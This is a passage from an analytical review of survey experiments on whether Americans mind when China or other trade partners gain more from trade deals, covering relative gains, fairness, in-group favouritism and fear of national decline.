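Fear of retaliation does not appear to explain the fall in support. Such fear would have been reasonable, because a country that loses a lot from American import limits has more reason to answer with limits of its own, and the United States was in the middle of such an exchange in 2018. But respondents who read the extra sentence did not mention retaliation more often than those who did not read it. Yeung and Quek also found no sign that people who dislike taking risks reacted more strongly than others, as they should have if fear of retaliation were the cause.

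Alternatively, respondents may have wanted to spare the partner now to get better terms later. Only a few wrote about the importance of free trade, which might hint at this motive.

Concern for total welfare is harder to exclude, as Yeung and Quek acknowledge. In the example above, import limits leave the world better off by 1 if the United States gains 2 and the partner loses 1, but worse off by 3 if the partner loses 5. The extra sentence therefore changed both the harm to foreigners and whether the policy did more harm than good overall. Very few respondents wrote about total welfare, but all of those who did had read the extra sentence. An experiment could separate the two concerns by adding a gain for third countries large enough to make the total positive again. People who care about the total should then support the policy again, while people who object to hurting the partner should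 still oppose it.

Another explanation could account for every row of the table. The text did not say how large the American gain was, so someone who reads that the Chinese gain, or the Chinese loss, is significantly greater may conclude that the American gain is small. A respondent who cared only about absolute gains would then lower their rating in all four cases, as respondents did. The written answers suggest that this is not the full explanation, because the extra sentence made people write more about harm to others. But there is no similar evidence for the win-win result. Fixing the American gain at, say, $20 billion and varying only the Chinese gain would remove the doubt.

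### Nationalists, hawks and Republicans

Yeung and Quek asked a random three-quarters of their respondents whether "everyone should support their country even when it is wrong", and classified those who agreed as nationalists. Nationalists reacted especially strongly to unequal gains when the partner was China, and they were less reluctant to harm China than Country X. Republicans and hawks, who favour a tough foreign policy, showed a similar pattern. Doves and non-Republicans resembled non-nationalists.

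This helps to reconcile the experiment with Gadarian and McDowell's, in which Republicans liked sanctions better when China stood to lose more. In the sample as a whole, larger Chinese losses made people like import limits less, but one would expect that reluctance to be weakest among Republicans. Yeung and Quek also mentioned no unfair trade by the partner, and people may be less reluctant to harm a country that they think deserves it. In addition, they wrote about the welfare of citizens rather than lost exports.

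People other than Republicans also disliked gaining less than China. When Yeung and Quek excluded Republicans, support for opening trade with China still fell from 4.71 to 4.13 (p = 0.007, among 297 people). In Mutz and Kim's earlier experiment, the people who opposed a win-win policy because it also benefited the partner tended to be Republicans. Yeung and Quek attribute the difference to design, since Mutz and Kim asked about jobs, and job losses affect opinion on trade very strongly.

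The remaining 138 people were Republicans. If the computer assigned half of them to each group, their average must have dropped from about 3.7 to about 2.7, or from mild approval to mild opposition. That is a larger fall than the 0.58 among everyone else, but with so few Republicans the difference could easily be chance. The clearer contrast is that, after reading that China would gain more, non-Republicans still favoured the deal while Republicans were, on average, slightly against it.

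Comparisons by nationalism or party are also weaker evidence than the main result, because researchers cannot assign these traits at random. The groups were also small. About 160 people in each of the eight groups answered the question about nationalism, and only some of them were nationalists.

### What the design cannot show

Yeung and Quek's win-win result shows that people dislike gaining significantly less than their trade partner, although they summarise it as people wanting to gain more. No group read about a deal from which Americans gained more than the Chinese, so someone who wants equal shares and someone who wants the United States ahead would have given the same answers. Yeung and Quek suggest testing such a deal in future research, along with policies under which Americans lose more than the partner gains. They also did not test a policy that hurts both countries, as a trade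 war does.

The control group's text did not say that the gains were equal. Yeung and Quek left this out on purpose, because the word "equal" might have made people think about fairness. As a result, it is unclear what split of the gains the control group imagined. Many Americans in 2018 probably assumed that China gained more from trade, which may partly explain the lower rating for China in the control group. The extra sentence gave those people no new information, so the true effect of going from equal to unequal gains could be larger than 0.71. It could also be smaller, if other respondents imagined a deal that favoured Americans.

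"Significantly greater" is also vague. One respondent may have imagined a Chinese gain 50% larger than the American one, and another a gain ten times as large. Without amounts, nobody can calculate k from these ratings or find how unequal a deal must be before it loses majority support.

Yeung and Quek's experiment referred to Chinese citizens rather than the Chinese state. Readers told that Chinese citizens will be better off may think of families with higher incomes, while those told that China will gain more may think of its government and armed forces. Yeung and Quek suggest testing a version about countries. That version would probably increase concern about unequal gains and reduce reluctance to do harm, since it is easier to feel sorry for people than for a state. If so, their experiment understates how strongly Americans react when a gain goes to the Chinese state.

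As in the 1990 poll on Japan, respondents also gave up nothing themselves.

Yeung and Quek recruited their respondents on Mechanical Turk, whose workers are not a random sample of Americans. This is a smaller problem than it may seem, because they reached the same conclusions after reweighting the data to match the population in age, gender, education and party. Reweighting cannot correct for traits they did not measure, such as how much time people spend online. But such a trait would bias the result only if it changed how people respond to a single sentence about trade, which is less likely than its changing their opinions about trade in general.

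### A later test with a forecast

In *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022) also criticised Yeung and Quek's experiment for keeping the balance of power between the two countries the same in every version. This meant it could not show whether people minded a larger Chinese gain because they feared losing power. Nguyen and colleagues therefore varied the forecast for American power. They surveyed 1,900 Americans online between November 2020 and February 2021, matching the sample to the population on traits such as gender, age and region, and ran a parallel survey in China.

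American respondents read that their government was considering a trade agreement with another country. One group received no further information. The others each saw one of three versions of a text and graph showing the size of both economies up to 2030. In one version the United States extended its lead over an unnamed country, in another an unnamed country overtook it, and in the third China overtook it. Respondents then rated the agreement from −2 ("strongly oppose") to 2 ("strongly support").

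Average support was 0.7 in the group given no forecast, 0.4 in the group told that an unnamed country would soon overtake the United States, and 0.1 in the group told that China would. A forecast of a growing American lead made no detectable difference. Yeung and Quek found the same asymmetry between the prospects of falling behind and moving further ahead.

Nguyen and colleagues describe these changes as drops of 43 and 86 per cent. The percentages are misleading because they depend on where the scale has its zero. If the same answers ran from 1 to 5, the averages would be 3.7, 3.4 and 3.1, and the drops would be 8 and 16 per cent. On either scale, the average American still leaned slightly towards an agreement with a China that was about to overtake the United States. The averages leave out the 27 per cent of Americans who answered "don't know", who may be the least interested in trade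 or the most torn about it.

This experiment is not a replication, because respondents read who would have the larger economy but not who would gain more from the agreement. The survey also had no group that read about China without a forecast, so the fall from 0.7 to 0.1 combines the effect of the forecast with the effect of China's name. The 2018 ratings suggest that the name alone lowers support. But the groups that read about the unnamed rival and about China both read about American decline, so the 0.3 points of the fall between them are most likely due to China itself.

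American opinion of China has warmed since both surveys. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) found in July 2025 that 53 per cent of Americans wanted friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40 per cent in 2024, with most of the change among Democrats and Independents. Warmer feelings would probably raise the average rating of a trade deal with China, but people might still rate a deal lower when the other country gains more. Non-Republicans also did so in 2018, and respondents may have done so, to a lesser degree, when the other country was not named.

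## Favouring one's own country and wanting a fair split

Yeung and Quek found that Americans liked a trade deal less when China gained significantly more from it. A wish to stay ahead of China would explain this, but so would a belief that the two countries should gain equally. Loyalty to compatriots can also look like rivalry, for instance when an American opposes a policy that creates jobs in China and eliminates jobs at home. To tell these motives apart, researchers need to ask about deals that people with different motives would judge differently.

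### What each motive would choose

In-group favouritism means giving more weight to the welfare of one's own group, here one's compatriots, than to the welfare of outsiders. We can write it in the same terms as Grieco's formula, where V is the American gain and W the Chinese gain:

U = V + aW

The weight a that an American gives to Chinese welfare lies between 0 and 1. An American with a = 1 counts everyone equally, and one with a = 0 ignores Chinese welfare. Grieco's formula rearranges to U = (1 + k)V − kW, so someone who seeks relative gains puts a negative weight on the Chinese gain, W. Someone who only favours compatriots may care very little about people in China, but doesn't mind if they do well.

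Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes. A strict believer in equal shares wants the smallest possible gap, whichever country is ahead.

The table compares three deals under each of the three motives, assuming k = 0.5 and a = 0.1. A higher score is better in the first two results columns, and a smaller gap is better in the last.

| Deal | Seeker of relative gains | Favourer of compatriots | Believer in equal shares (gap) |
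|---|---|---|---|
| America 5, China 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| America 5, China 8 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 3 |
| America 8, China 5 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 3 |

Of the three splits (American gain first), someone who seeks relative gains likes 8 and 5 best and 5 and 8 least. Someone who favours compatriots also likes 8 and 5 best, but prefers 5 and 8 to 5 and 5, because the Chinese gain more and Americans gain no less. If she gave Chinese gains no weight (a = 0), she would be indifferent between those two. Someone who believes in equal shares likes 5 and 5 best and has no preference between the other two.

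Choosing 8 and 5 over 5 and 5 is therefore poor evidence of a wish to beat China, because America also gets 3 more in absolute terms. A better test would add a fourth deal in which America gets 5 and China gets 2. Someone who seeks relative gains would score this deal 6.5 and prefer it to 5 and 5. Someone who favours their own country would score it 5.2 and prefer 5 and 5, as would someone who wants equal shares.

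### American jobs and foreign jobs

Mutz and Kim, in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, ran a test close to this one, in which the gains were jobs. In October 2013 they surveyed 3,170 Americans from a nationally representative panel about trade and about their attitudes to hierarchy and to other nations. In December, 2,350 of them took part in an experiment. The delay made the earlier questions unlikely to affect their answers.

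Each respondent read about one trade policy, randomly assigned to create American jobs and cost the trading partner jobs, do the reverse, or create jobs in both countries. The number of jobs also varied, in seven versions. Respondents rated the policy on a four-point scale.

Americans cared a great deal about whether their own country gained. Support averaged about 2.8 when Americans gained jobs. Mutz and Kim report that this was 69 per cent higher than when Americans lost jobs, which implies an average of about 1.6 in that case. Only 22 per cent favoured the most lopsided version, in which one American lost a job and 1,000 people in the partner country gained one.

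The other 78 per cent probably paid little attention to the numbers. Taken literally, their answers would mean that they valued one American job more than 1,000 foreign ones, which puts their a below 0.001. But average support rose only very slightly as the total number of jobs gained went up, so people seem to have reacted mainly to which country lost. Many explained their answers that way, and several wrote that Americans should "take care of our own first", which Mutz and Kim compare to the advice on aeroplanes to put on your own oxygen mask before helping others.

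These answers rule out the impartial American with a = 1, but they can't separate favouritism from a concern for relative gains, because someone who wants relative gains would also oppose a policy that loses America one job and gives its partner 1,000. Comparing the two policies that created American jobs is more useful, because Mutz and Kim held the American gain constant and changed only whether the partner gained or lost.

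The policy's effect on the partner made no detectable difference to support, which averaged 2.78 in one group and 2.74 in the other (p = 0.64). Someone seeking relative gains would have preferred the policy that hurt the partner, so the average respondent was not seeking them. The published statistics imply a margin of error between 0.12 and 0.2 points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. It would probably have detected one as large as the fall for China in 2018, which would be about 0.36 points on this shorter scale.

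People may also have disagreed about how much America gained. When Mutz and Kim checked respondents' understanding, they found that people thought the American gain was larger when the partner lost jobs than when both countries gained, although the text promised the same gain in both cases. Someone who cared only about American jobs should then have preferred the policy that hurt the partner. Average support for that policy was no higher, so something must have lowered it, possibly a reluctance to put foreigners out of work. About 19 per cent of the people who read that the partner would lose jobs wrote a comment that favoured foreigners or criticised Americans, compared with 10 per cent of those who read that Americans would lose jobs.

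### Hierarchy and zero-sum thinking

There was no difference on average because people reacted in opposite ways. In the October survey, Mutz and Kim had measured social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups over equality. Respondents below the median preferred the policy that created jobs in both countries, while those above it preferred the policy that hurt the partner. The latter group is the clearest example in this literature of Americans who want their country further ahead.

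Zero-sum thinking had a similar effect. Mutz and Kim classed people as zero-sum thinkers if they had said in October that trade helps employment in one country and hurts it in the other. These people made up about half the sample, and they liked the policy that hurt the partner far better than the one that helped both. The two traits were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), and each still mattered when Mutz and Kim analysed them together.

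The zero-sum result is harder to interpret than the one for social dominance. Almost everyone labelled zero-sum thought that trade hurt American jobs and helped foreign ones, and under 1 per cent of the sample thought the opposite. So the label identifies people who believed that America was losing from trade, not people who believed in general that one side's gain is the other's loss. If they read that a new policy will create jobs in both countries, they have good reason to doubt that it will create American ones. They might oppose the policy because they expect it to cost American jobs, without caring how the partner does.

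People high in either trait tended to be white, conservative and Republican, so the traits may not have caused the difference. In the experiment, Democrats were more supportive than Republicans of the policy that helped both countries, and less supportive of the one that hurt the partner country.

Mutz and Lee (2020), in *How Much is One American Worth?*, extended this work with two survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and Canadians, again looking at how people weigh jobs gained and lost at home against jobs gained and lost abroad. They distinguished ethnocentric valuation, which is valuing compatriots' livelihoods more than foreigners', from moral exclusion, which is giving foreigners' livelihoods no weight. In the formula above, ethnocentric valuation corresponds to a small *a* and moral exclusion to an *a* of zero.

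Mutz and Lee argue that people everywhere value their compatriots' livelihoods more than foreigners', and that this bias is stronger in people who see trade as a competition and in people who like competition. They chose Canada for comparison because Canadians and Americans have different attitudes to competition. If they are right, the weight a isn't fixed, and an American who sees an agreement as a contest will care less about the other country than one who sees it as an exchange. But comparing two countries can't by itself show that attitudes to competition cause the difference in bias, because Canada differs from the United States in many other ways, including its dependence on trade with its much larger neighbour.

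### Equal concessions

For *Fair Play?*, Brutger and Rathbun asked people in the autumn of 2017 whether a deal was fair, a question missing from both of those articles. In their first experiment, 3,136 Americans read that the United States was considering an agreement with "one of its trading partners", under which each side would cut its average tariffs by 30, 60 or 90 per cent. The computer chose each side's cut separately, so the cuts could be equal, larger on the American side (an unfavourable deal) or larger on the partner's side (a favourable one). Respondents rated the deal's fairness and their support for it, both from −2 to 2.

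Participants judged equal tariff cuts the fairest, deals favouring the United States less fair, and deals favouring its partner the least fair. Even the deal most tilted towards the United States, in which it cut tariffs by 30 per cent and its partner by 90, scored 0.18 points lower on fairness than one in which both cut by 90. So people's judgements of fairness did not depend only on what helped their own country.

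About 51 per cent of people supported the equal deals, and support for deals that favoured the United States was within one percentage point of that. About 31 per cent supported the deals unfavourable to the United States. People thought a deal was less fair when the American disadvantage was larger, rating a deal in which the United States cut by 90 per cent and its partner by 30 as less fair than one in which the United States cut by 60 per cent and its partner by 30. The size of an American advantage made no significant difference to how fair they thought a deal was.

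Americans care about equality, but they notice an injustice to their own country more readily than an injustice to another. Brutger and Rathbun call this "asymmetric" fairness in their published 2021 article and "myopic" fairness in an earlier version. Earlier psychological experiments found a similar pattern among individuals, who dislike having less than someone else far more than they dislike having more.

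People can want an advantage and still think it unfair, and the experiment gives some sign that they do. Brutger and Rathbun compared deals that favoured America with equal ones. They estimated that the equal deals' greater fairness raised support for them by 0.15 points, and that the appeal of an American advantage raised support for the favourable deals by about as much. These estimates depend on the strong assumption that nothing else influences both people's judgements of a deal and their support for it. Someone who dislikes a deal for another reason may well call it unfair, and the estimate would then overstate the effect of fairness.

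The experiment also differs from the deals of 5 and 8 in the table because its text never said that both countries would gain. Economists think that a country's consumers benefit when it cuts its own tariffs, but much of the public sees such a cut as a sacrifice. A respondent who saw an American cut of 90 per cent in return for a foreign cut of 30 per cent may have concluded that the United States would lose outright. If so, she was objecting to an absolute loss. This can't fully explain the results, since the same reasoning should have made favourable deals more popular than equal ones, but people who mind losses more than they value gains would respond in roughly the way observed.

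### Equal shares and earned shares

Fairness can also mean that each side gets out what it puts in, which researchers call equity rather than equality. Under an equity standard, a deal that gives America 8 and China 5 is fair if Americans contributed more. People can therefore choose the standard of fairness that favours them. Brutger and Rathbun describe an experiment by DeScioli and colleagues in which one person typed three paragraphs and another proofread only one of them. Typists tended to say that a 75 per cent share for the typist was fair, while proofreaders preferred an equal split. In a follow-up, people often changed their view of what was fair once they knew which job they had.

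Brutger and Rathbun's second experiment, with 3,201 people, tested whether Americans relax the standard of fairness for their country too. Respondents read about an existing free trade agreement that had led to balanced trade or to a two-to-one imbalance in favour of either America or the other country. They also read that American workers were twice as productive as the other country's, half as productive, or about equally productive.

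People again rated balanced trade the fairest result, 0.43 points above an American deficit and 0.14 points above an American surplus. The highest rating went to balanced trade between equally productive workforces. People thought a surplus was fairer if American workers were more productive, but they did not think a deficit was fairer if foreign workers were. An American who thinks her country has earned its lead in AI could reason the same way about equal limits on computing power.

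Politicians usually use "fair" to mean equal treatment rather than an equal split. Brutger and Rathbun searched the public statements of American presidents since 1948 and found 584 references to fair trade. Only 96 were specific enough to classify, and 88 of those were complaints that other countries treated American goods unequally. Only three complained about a trade imbalance without mentioning unequal treatment. A voter who shares this idea of fairness may accept a deal that gives America 5 and China 8 if both countries follow the same rules, though neither experiment tested this.

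The asymmetry was stronger among people who felt closely attached to their country. It was weaker among those whom Brutger and Rathbun call cooperative internationalists, who want the United States to help other countries and work through international organisations. Even cooperative internationalists thought American disadvantages were less fair than American advantages.

### Black and White Americans

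A 2025 reanalysis of the tariff experiment, limited to the 2,674 respondents who identified as White or Black, found that the asymmetry depended heavily on race. White respondents rated favourable deals about 0.58 points fairer than unfavourable ones. Black respondents rated the two about equally fair, with a difference of 0.02 points, and rated equal deals slightly fairer than either, as people who believe strictly in equal shares would.

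Only 8 per cent of these respondents were Black, about 214 people, or roughly 70 for each type of deal. The difference of 0.02 therefore has a margin of error of about a third of a point. We can be fairly confident that Black respondents showed less asymmetry than White respondents, but not that they showed none.

Respondents' support for the deals didn't match their sense of fairness exactly. Black respondents supported favourable deals somewhat more than unfavourable ones, although they found both equally unfair. They supported favourable and equal deals to the same extent. White respondents supported favourable deals 0.65 points more than unfavourable ones and only 0.09 points more than equal ones (p < 0.07). Someone can evidently think an American advantage is unfair and still prefer it to an American disadvantage.

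The researchers attribute the difference to history. They argue that the law and the government have long protected White Americans' interests, so White Americans experience falling behind as a loss, while Black Americans are used to policies that leave them behind and see an unfavourable deal as nothing new. The researchers also cite a separate question about what fairness means, to which Black respondents more often answered "treating everyone equally" and White respondents more often chose rewarding those who contribute most and work hardest.

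Nationalism did not account for the racial difference. White Democrats and White liberals were also asymmetric, though somewhat less so than White conservatives, and working in an industry exposed to imports made no significant difference. These results weaken the obvious alternative explanations, but the experiment didn't test the historical explanation directly.

### Which motive fits which result

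In-group favouritism explains why so few Americans would accept job losses at home in exchange for much larger gains abroad. It also fits Mutz and Kim's finding that, once American jobs were secure, the average respondent didn't care what happened to jobs in the partner country. But it gives people no reason to object more to a deal that gives America 5 and China 8 than to one that gives each country 5, although the drop in support that Yeung and Quek measured suggests they would.

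A belief in equal shares explains that objection, and it fits the high fairness ratings that Brutger and Rathbun recorded for equal deals. But a strict version of that belief predicts that Americans would dislike a split of 8 and 5 as much as one of 5 and 8. Black respondents' fairness ratings fit this prediction, but White respondents' fairness ratings don't, and neither group's support for the deals does.

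A wish for relative gains also explains the objection to a split of 5 and 8. But it does not explain most people's preferences when the imbalance favours their own country. Someone seeking relative gains should want the partner to lose jobs and prefer favourable tariff deals to equal ones, and most people do not. The explanation fits people high in social dominance orientation much better than the public as a whole.

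A one-sided account fits the averages best, in which people want their own country to do well and dislike falling behind but get little satisfaction from a bigger lead. For such a person, Grieco's k is above zero when the partner is ahead and about zero when it is behind. If k is 0.5 when China leads, she would score 5 for each country at 5, 5 for America and 8 for China at 3.5, and 8 for America and 5 for China at 8. She would also be indifferent between a partner that gains as many jobs as America and one that loses jobs, as Mutz and Kim's average respondent was.

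But averages like these can arise even if hardly anyone thinks this way. Suppose half of Americans seek relative gains, with k = 0.5, and the other half believe in equal shares and subtract 0.5 points for each unit of the gap, whichever country is ahead. When China is ahead by 3, both halves subtract 1.5 points. When America is ahead by 3, the first half adds 1.5 and the second subtracts 1.5, so the average doesn't change. The public would seem to fear falling behind and not to care about leading, although half of Americans like to lead and the other half object to it.

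The opposite reactions in Mutz and Kim's experiment suggest that the real public is at least partly a mixture of people who favour their own country and people who want a fair split. If so, both groups would oppose a deal from which China gains more, but they would disagree about one from which America gains more. Asking the same people about gains of 5 and 5, 5 and 8, 8 and 5, and 5 and 2 would show how many belong to each group.

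The partner country is unnamed in all of these comparisons. Mutz and Kim, and Mutz and Lee, write only of "trading partner" countries, and Brutger and Rathbun's texts refer to "the other country". The 2025 reanalysis used the same data and left the effect of the partner's identity to future research. Some respondents will have imagined a particular country. Mutz and Kim suggest that Americans may think mainly of countries such as China when they think about trading partners, but we don't know how many of their respondents did.

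There is a little evidence that Americans still favour equal splits when the other side is a rival. Brutger and Rathbun cite a 2016 experiment by Matthew Gottfried and Robert Trager about a hypothetical territorial dispute with Russia. Americans greatly disliked a division that left the United States with less, and supported an equal division slightly more than one that favoured their own country.

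## Military threat and the fear of national decline

Brutger and Rathbun, like Mutz and Kim, did not name the partner country. Realists worry about partners strong and hostile enough to turn a larger gain into a danger. On the realist account, Americans who rate a trade deal lower because China gains more are thinking about what China might do with the gain.

China could spend its extra wealth on ships and missiles. It could also become the larger economy and set more of the rules of trade and diplomacy, which might leave Americans worse off even without a war. Unlike fear of attack, which should apply only to hostile countries, fear of decline should apply to any country big enough to overtake the United States, including a friendly one such as Japan in 1990.

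### How fear of danger resembles a wish to be first

A voter who cares only about American welfare can answer a survey as if she hated being second. Suppose a deal brings the United States 2 and its partner 5. She thinks that each unit of the partner's lead adds one percentage point to the chance of a war, and that the United States would lose 100 in that war. The gap of 3 then means an expected loss of 3, so the deal is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to her, and she opposes it. Grieco's formula gives the same score with k = 1. Her k is the added chance of war per unit of the partner's lead multiplied by the loss from war, which is what Powell meant by a reduced form.

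If the partner were Canada, she would put the added chance of war at zero, so her k would also be zero and she would accept the deal. Someone who simply hates coming second would still object to Canada's larger gain. The danger account therefore predicts that k will change with the partner.

It also predicts that people will care less about a gap in their own favour. If the United States is well ahead, the chance of war may already be close to zero, so a bigger lead can't reduce it much. This matches the one-sided pattern in the averages from the trade experiments.

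Lieshout's point about the missing alternative applies to her too. If China would sell the same goods to Europe and still gain 4, refusing the deal leaves the United States with 0 and a gap of 4. That scores −4, so she should accept the deal, which scores −1. Survey questions rarely include such alternatives, so respondents have to guess whether a refusal would hold China back.

### Russia, China, Japan and Canada

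Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, tested whether concern for relative gains depends on the circumstances. One of his survey questions described an agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to its partner (Russia, China, Japan or Canada).

These four countries make a good test because they posed different threats to the United States. At the time, Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons and an economy smaller than Canada's. Japan had the world's second-largest economy and was an American ally. China was a possible military and economic rival, and Canada was neither. Respondents who feared an attack should have objected most to Russia and China, those who feared being overtaken should have objected most to Japan and China, and those who wanted equal shares should have objected to all four equally.

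Rousseau found that the importance of relative gains varied with people's beliefs, the nature of the opponent and the situation, and that it was greater when the issue was security. The danger account predicts both the difference between opponents and the extra weight on security, while a general wish to come first predicts neither. But a country's name brings to mind more than its army and economy. Americans may trust Canada to keep its promises, or may like Canadians and want them to do well, and either would make a larger Canadian gain easier to accept.

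Many of Rousseau's respondents didn't think in terms of relative gains. Some wanted equal outcomes. Others considered the gap between the two sides when both gained, but only their own side's result when it lost.

Grieco's formula predicts that anyone who refuses the deal that gives the United States 2 and its partner 5 will also support a tariff that costs the United States 1 and its partner 4. Under the combined rule, a person can refuse the deal but will still oppose the tariff, because it costs Americans 1. A public that dislikes large Chinese gains may therefore not want a trade war, even one that China would lose.

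Rousseau also linked people's survey answers to how they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A repeated game reveals more about relative gains than the single round that Kuroda, Li and colleagues used with American and Chinese students. Two players who meet many times can both do well by cooperating, but neither finishes ahead. Cooperation therefore appeals more to a player who wants the most points than to one who wants to finish ahead. In both kinds of game, though, a player might defect out of competitiveness or fear of being cheated, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

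### Allies and enemies

In an experiment published in 2001, Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro varied the type of trading partner, whereas Rousseau compared named countries. Their twelve trade scenarios differed in who gained more, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. One aim was to find "intuitive neorealists", ordinary people who judge trade as Waltz would, by its effect on power.

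Someone who fears a military threat should mind a larger foreign gain mainly when the partner is an enemy. A poor ally can neither attack the United States nor overtake it soon, so someone who objects to its larger gain probably wants equal shares or wants to be ahead. Someone who accepts a larger gain for a poor country but not for a rich one may think that the poor country needs it more.

Nguyen and colleagues cite this experiment as part of the evidence that people are generally critical of unequal gains from trade. But "ally" and "enemy" are strong words, and many people will oppose trade with an enemy before they consider who gains more. The informative comparison is between how much support falls when an enemy gains more and how much it falls when an ally gains more.

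### A forecast of being overtaken

Nguyen and colleagues varied the balance of power directly, by showing Americans different forecasts of the size of the two economies. They expected people to use these forecasts as a shortcut, because few voters can work out what a trade agreement will do for their country, but most can understand whether the country is rising or falling. They expected voters who see it falling to take this as a sign that the world economy works against them, even if the country is still getting richer.

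The graphs showed real figures up to 2018 and projections up to 2030. After reading the text, respondents had to say which economy would be larger, and those who answered wrongly saw the forecast again. So the treatment groups knew the forecast, whether or not they believed it. Some of the control group probably knew a similar forecast. On 26 December 2020, during the survey, Reuters reported a prediction that China would become the largest economy by 2028. If some of the control group did know such a forecast, the experiment understates the effect of hearing this news for the first time.

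The 43 and 86 per cent falls in support come from the 2022 working paper. *Great Power Dynamics and International Economic Cooperation*, the later journal article by Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2024), reaches the same broad conclusion that citizens of a rising power support trade with its rival more than citizens of a declining one.

Across all four American groups, about 56 per cent of those who gave an opinion supported the agreement, 29 per cent neither supported nor opposed it, and 15 per cent opposed it. Opposition was uncommon even though three of the four groups had read a forecast, and two of the three forecasts were about American decline. The group that read about China was much closer to an even split, with an average of 0.1.

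The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues used only GDP forecasts. Their pilot studies also included forecasts of military spending, but they dropped these to keep the groups large enough. The experiment is therefore good evidence about fear of economic decline but much weaker evidence about fear of attack.

### What people expected to lose

Nguyen and colleagues also asked whether the United States would gain or lose from the international order over the next ten years, again on a scale from −2 to 2. The control group averaged 0.5. The groups that read about American decline averaged below zero, meaning that on average they expected their country to lose.

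Nguyen and colleagues compared support for the agreement among people who read about a rising United States and people who read about a declining one. They used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. The analysis suggested that 97 per cent of the difference in support came from differences in what people expected their country to gain or lose. In the Chinese sample, the figure was 63 per cent.

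If the 97 per cent is right, it supports Powell's reading more than Grieco's. People who oppose an agreement because they expect the United States to lose from the international order are concerned about American losses, and the gap matters to them as a sign of those losses. However, some respondents may have thought that a country "loses" whenever another overtakes it, in which case their answer to the question about prospects already expressed a concern for relative gains.

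The 97 per cent figure is also much less certain than the fall in support. The computer assigned the forecasts at random, but people's expectations came partly from their own outlook. Someone who is gloomy about the country tends to give low answers to both questions, and the analysis would count this as an effect of the expectation. Nguyen and colleagues checked how sensitive their result was to this kind of problem and judged it robust. Answering the two questions close together may also have encouraged people to answer consistently.

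The forecast of an American rise made almost no difference. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because Americans already assumed their country would stay ahead, and because people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Another possible explanation, from the danger account, is that people who already feel safe gain little from feeling safer.

### How much of the effect is the word "China"

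Both surveys gave only some groups a country name together with a forecast. The table shows average support for the agreement in each group. The figure for Chinese respondents who read about the United States is calculated from the 28 per cent fall that Nguyen and colleagues report.

| Forecast | Americans, unnamed partner | Americans, partner is China | Chinese, unnamed partner | Chinese, partner is the United States |
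|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | no such group | 0.8 | no such group |
| Own country rising | about 0.7 | no such group | slightly above 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Own country declining | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | no such group |

Among Americans, the forecast of decline and the name "China" each account for about 0.3 points of the 0.6-point fall. The margin of error on each part is roughly 0.15 points, given the spread of answers, so neither is likely to be due to chance, but the exact split is uncertain.

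Naming China had a similar effect in Yeung and Quek's experiment, where it lowered support for opening trade by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale when the text didn't mention unequal gains. That is about 8 per cent of the scale's range, and the 0.3-point effect in the later survey is about the same share of its own scale. Because the two experiments used different samples and texts, their agreement suggests that Americans have some objection to trade with China that doesn't depend on reading about unequal gains or decline.

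The Chinese answers show more clearly that naming the rival matters by itself. Chinese respondents who read that their country was rising were less willing to trade when the partner was the United States than when it was unnamed. The news about China's position was the same in both cases, so fear of decline can't explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to tensions between the two governments.

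The name "China" could make Americans think of the Chinese armed forces, but also of lost factory jobs, one-party rule, complaints about unfair trade and, in the winter of 2020–21, the pandemic. The 0.3 points that the name accounts for may therefore include some fear of attack, and it would be a mistake to count them as prejudice alone. Two more groups would help separate fear of attack from prejudice. One would read that the United States is pulling away from China, and the other would read about an unnamed country that is both overtaking the United States and building up its navy. If Americans objected to China because of its power, they should object much less to a China that is falling behind.

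The unnamed country may not have been anonymous either. When Nguyen and colleagues asked respondents which country they had in mind, 18 per cent of the Americans who read about an unnamed partner said China. Excluding these people did not substantively change the results. The check is reasonable but imperfect, because a text about a country that will soon overtake the United States is more likely to bring China to mind than a text about one that won't. Excluding those who named China therefore removes different kinds of people from each group.

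Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally to being overtaken by an unnamed country. When the country was China, Republican support fell by 0.9 points compared with Republicans in the control group, a significantly larger drop than among Democrats. Independents and people without a party reacted much like Republicans. The three groups were similar in size and support fell by 0.6 points overall, so Democrats must have moved far less. Fear of decline seems to be common to both parties, while hostility to China was stronger outside the Democratic Party.

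Nationalism did not noticeably change the Americans' reactions, although it mattered in Yeung and Quek's experiment. The two surveys measured nationalism at different times and probably in different ways, so the contrast is hard to interpret.

Nguyen and colleagues used respondents' postcodes to identify how much competition from Chinese imports their counties had faced. In the more exposed counties, support was 0.82 without a forecast, 0.3 when an unnamed country was overtaking the United States and 0.0 when that country was China. Part of the reaction to "decline" may therefore come from people who have seen local factories close and are reminded of it by a graph of a rising foreign economy. But support also fell substantially, though by less, in the less exposed counties, so lost jobs are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

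### When trade becomes a security issue

If people fear a rival's gains because of what it could do with them, they should think of trade with that rival as a matter of national security. Park and Kinne (2022), in *Trading with China, Is It Really a Security Issue?*, a preliminary draft, tested what makes Americans think this way. They gave students at the University of California, Davis, short texts in the form of online news articles. They wanted to compare four possible influences:

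- politicians who call trade with China a threat
- tariffs that the government justifies on grounds of national security
- personal economic losses from trade
- a shrinking gap in power between the United States and China

Their initial results suggest that the shrinking gap had the strongest effect. This supports the results of Nguyen and colleagues with a different kind of evidence, because people connected relative power with security without any mention of who gains more from a particular deal.

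Park and Kinne's second experiment compared China with Canada, and found that merely mentioning the negative economic effects of trade could make people see it as a security issue even when the partner was Canada. It is implausible that participants feared a Canadian invasion, so some people evidently use "national security" for anything that seriously harms the country, including lost jobs. A respondent who calls trade with China a security threat may therefore not be thinking about war. The participants were students who took part for extra credit. They were younger and better educated than most Americans, and had no memory of the Cold War.

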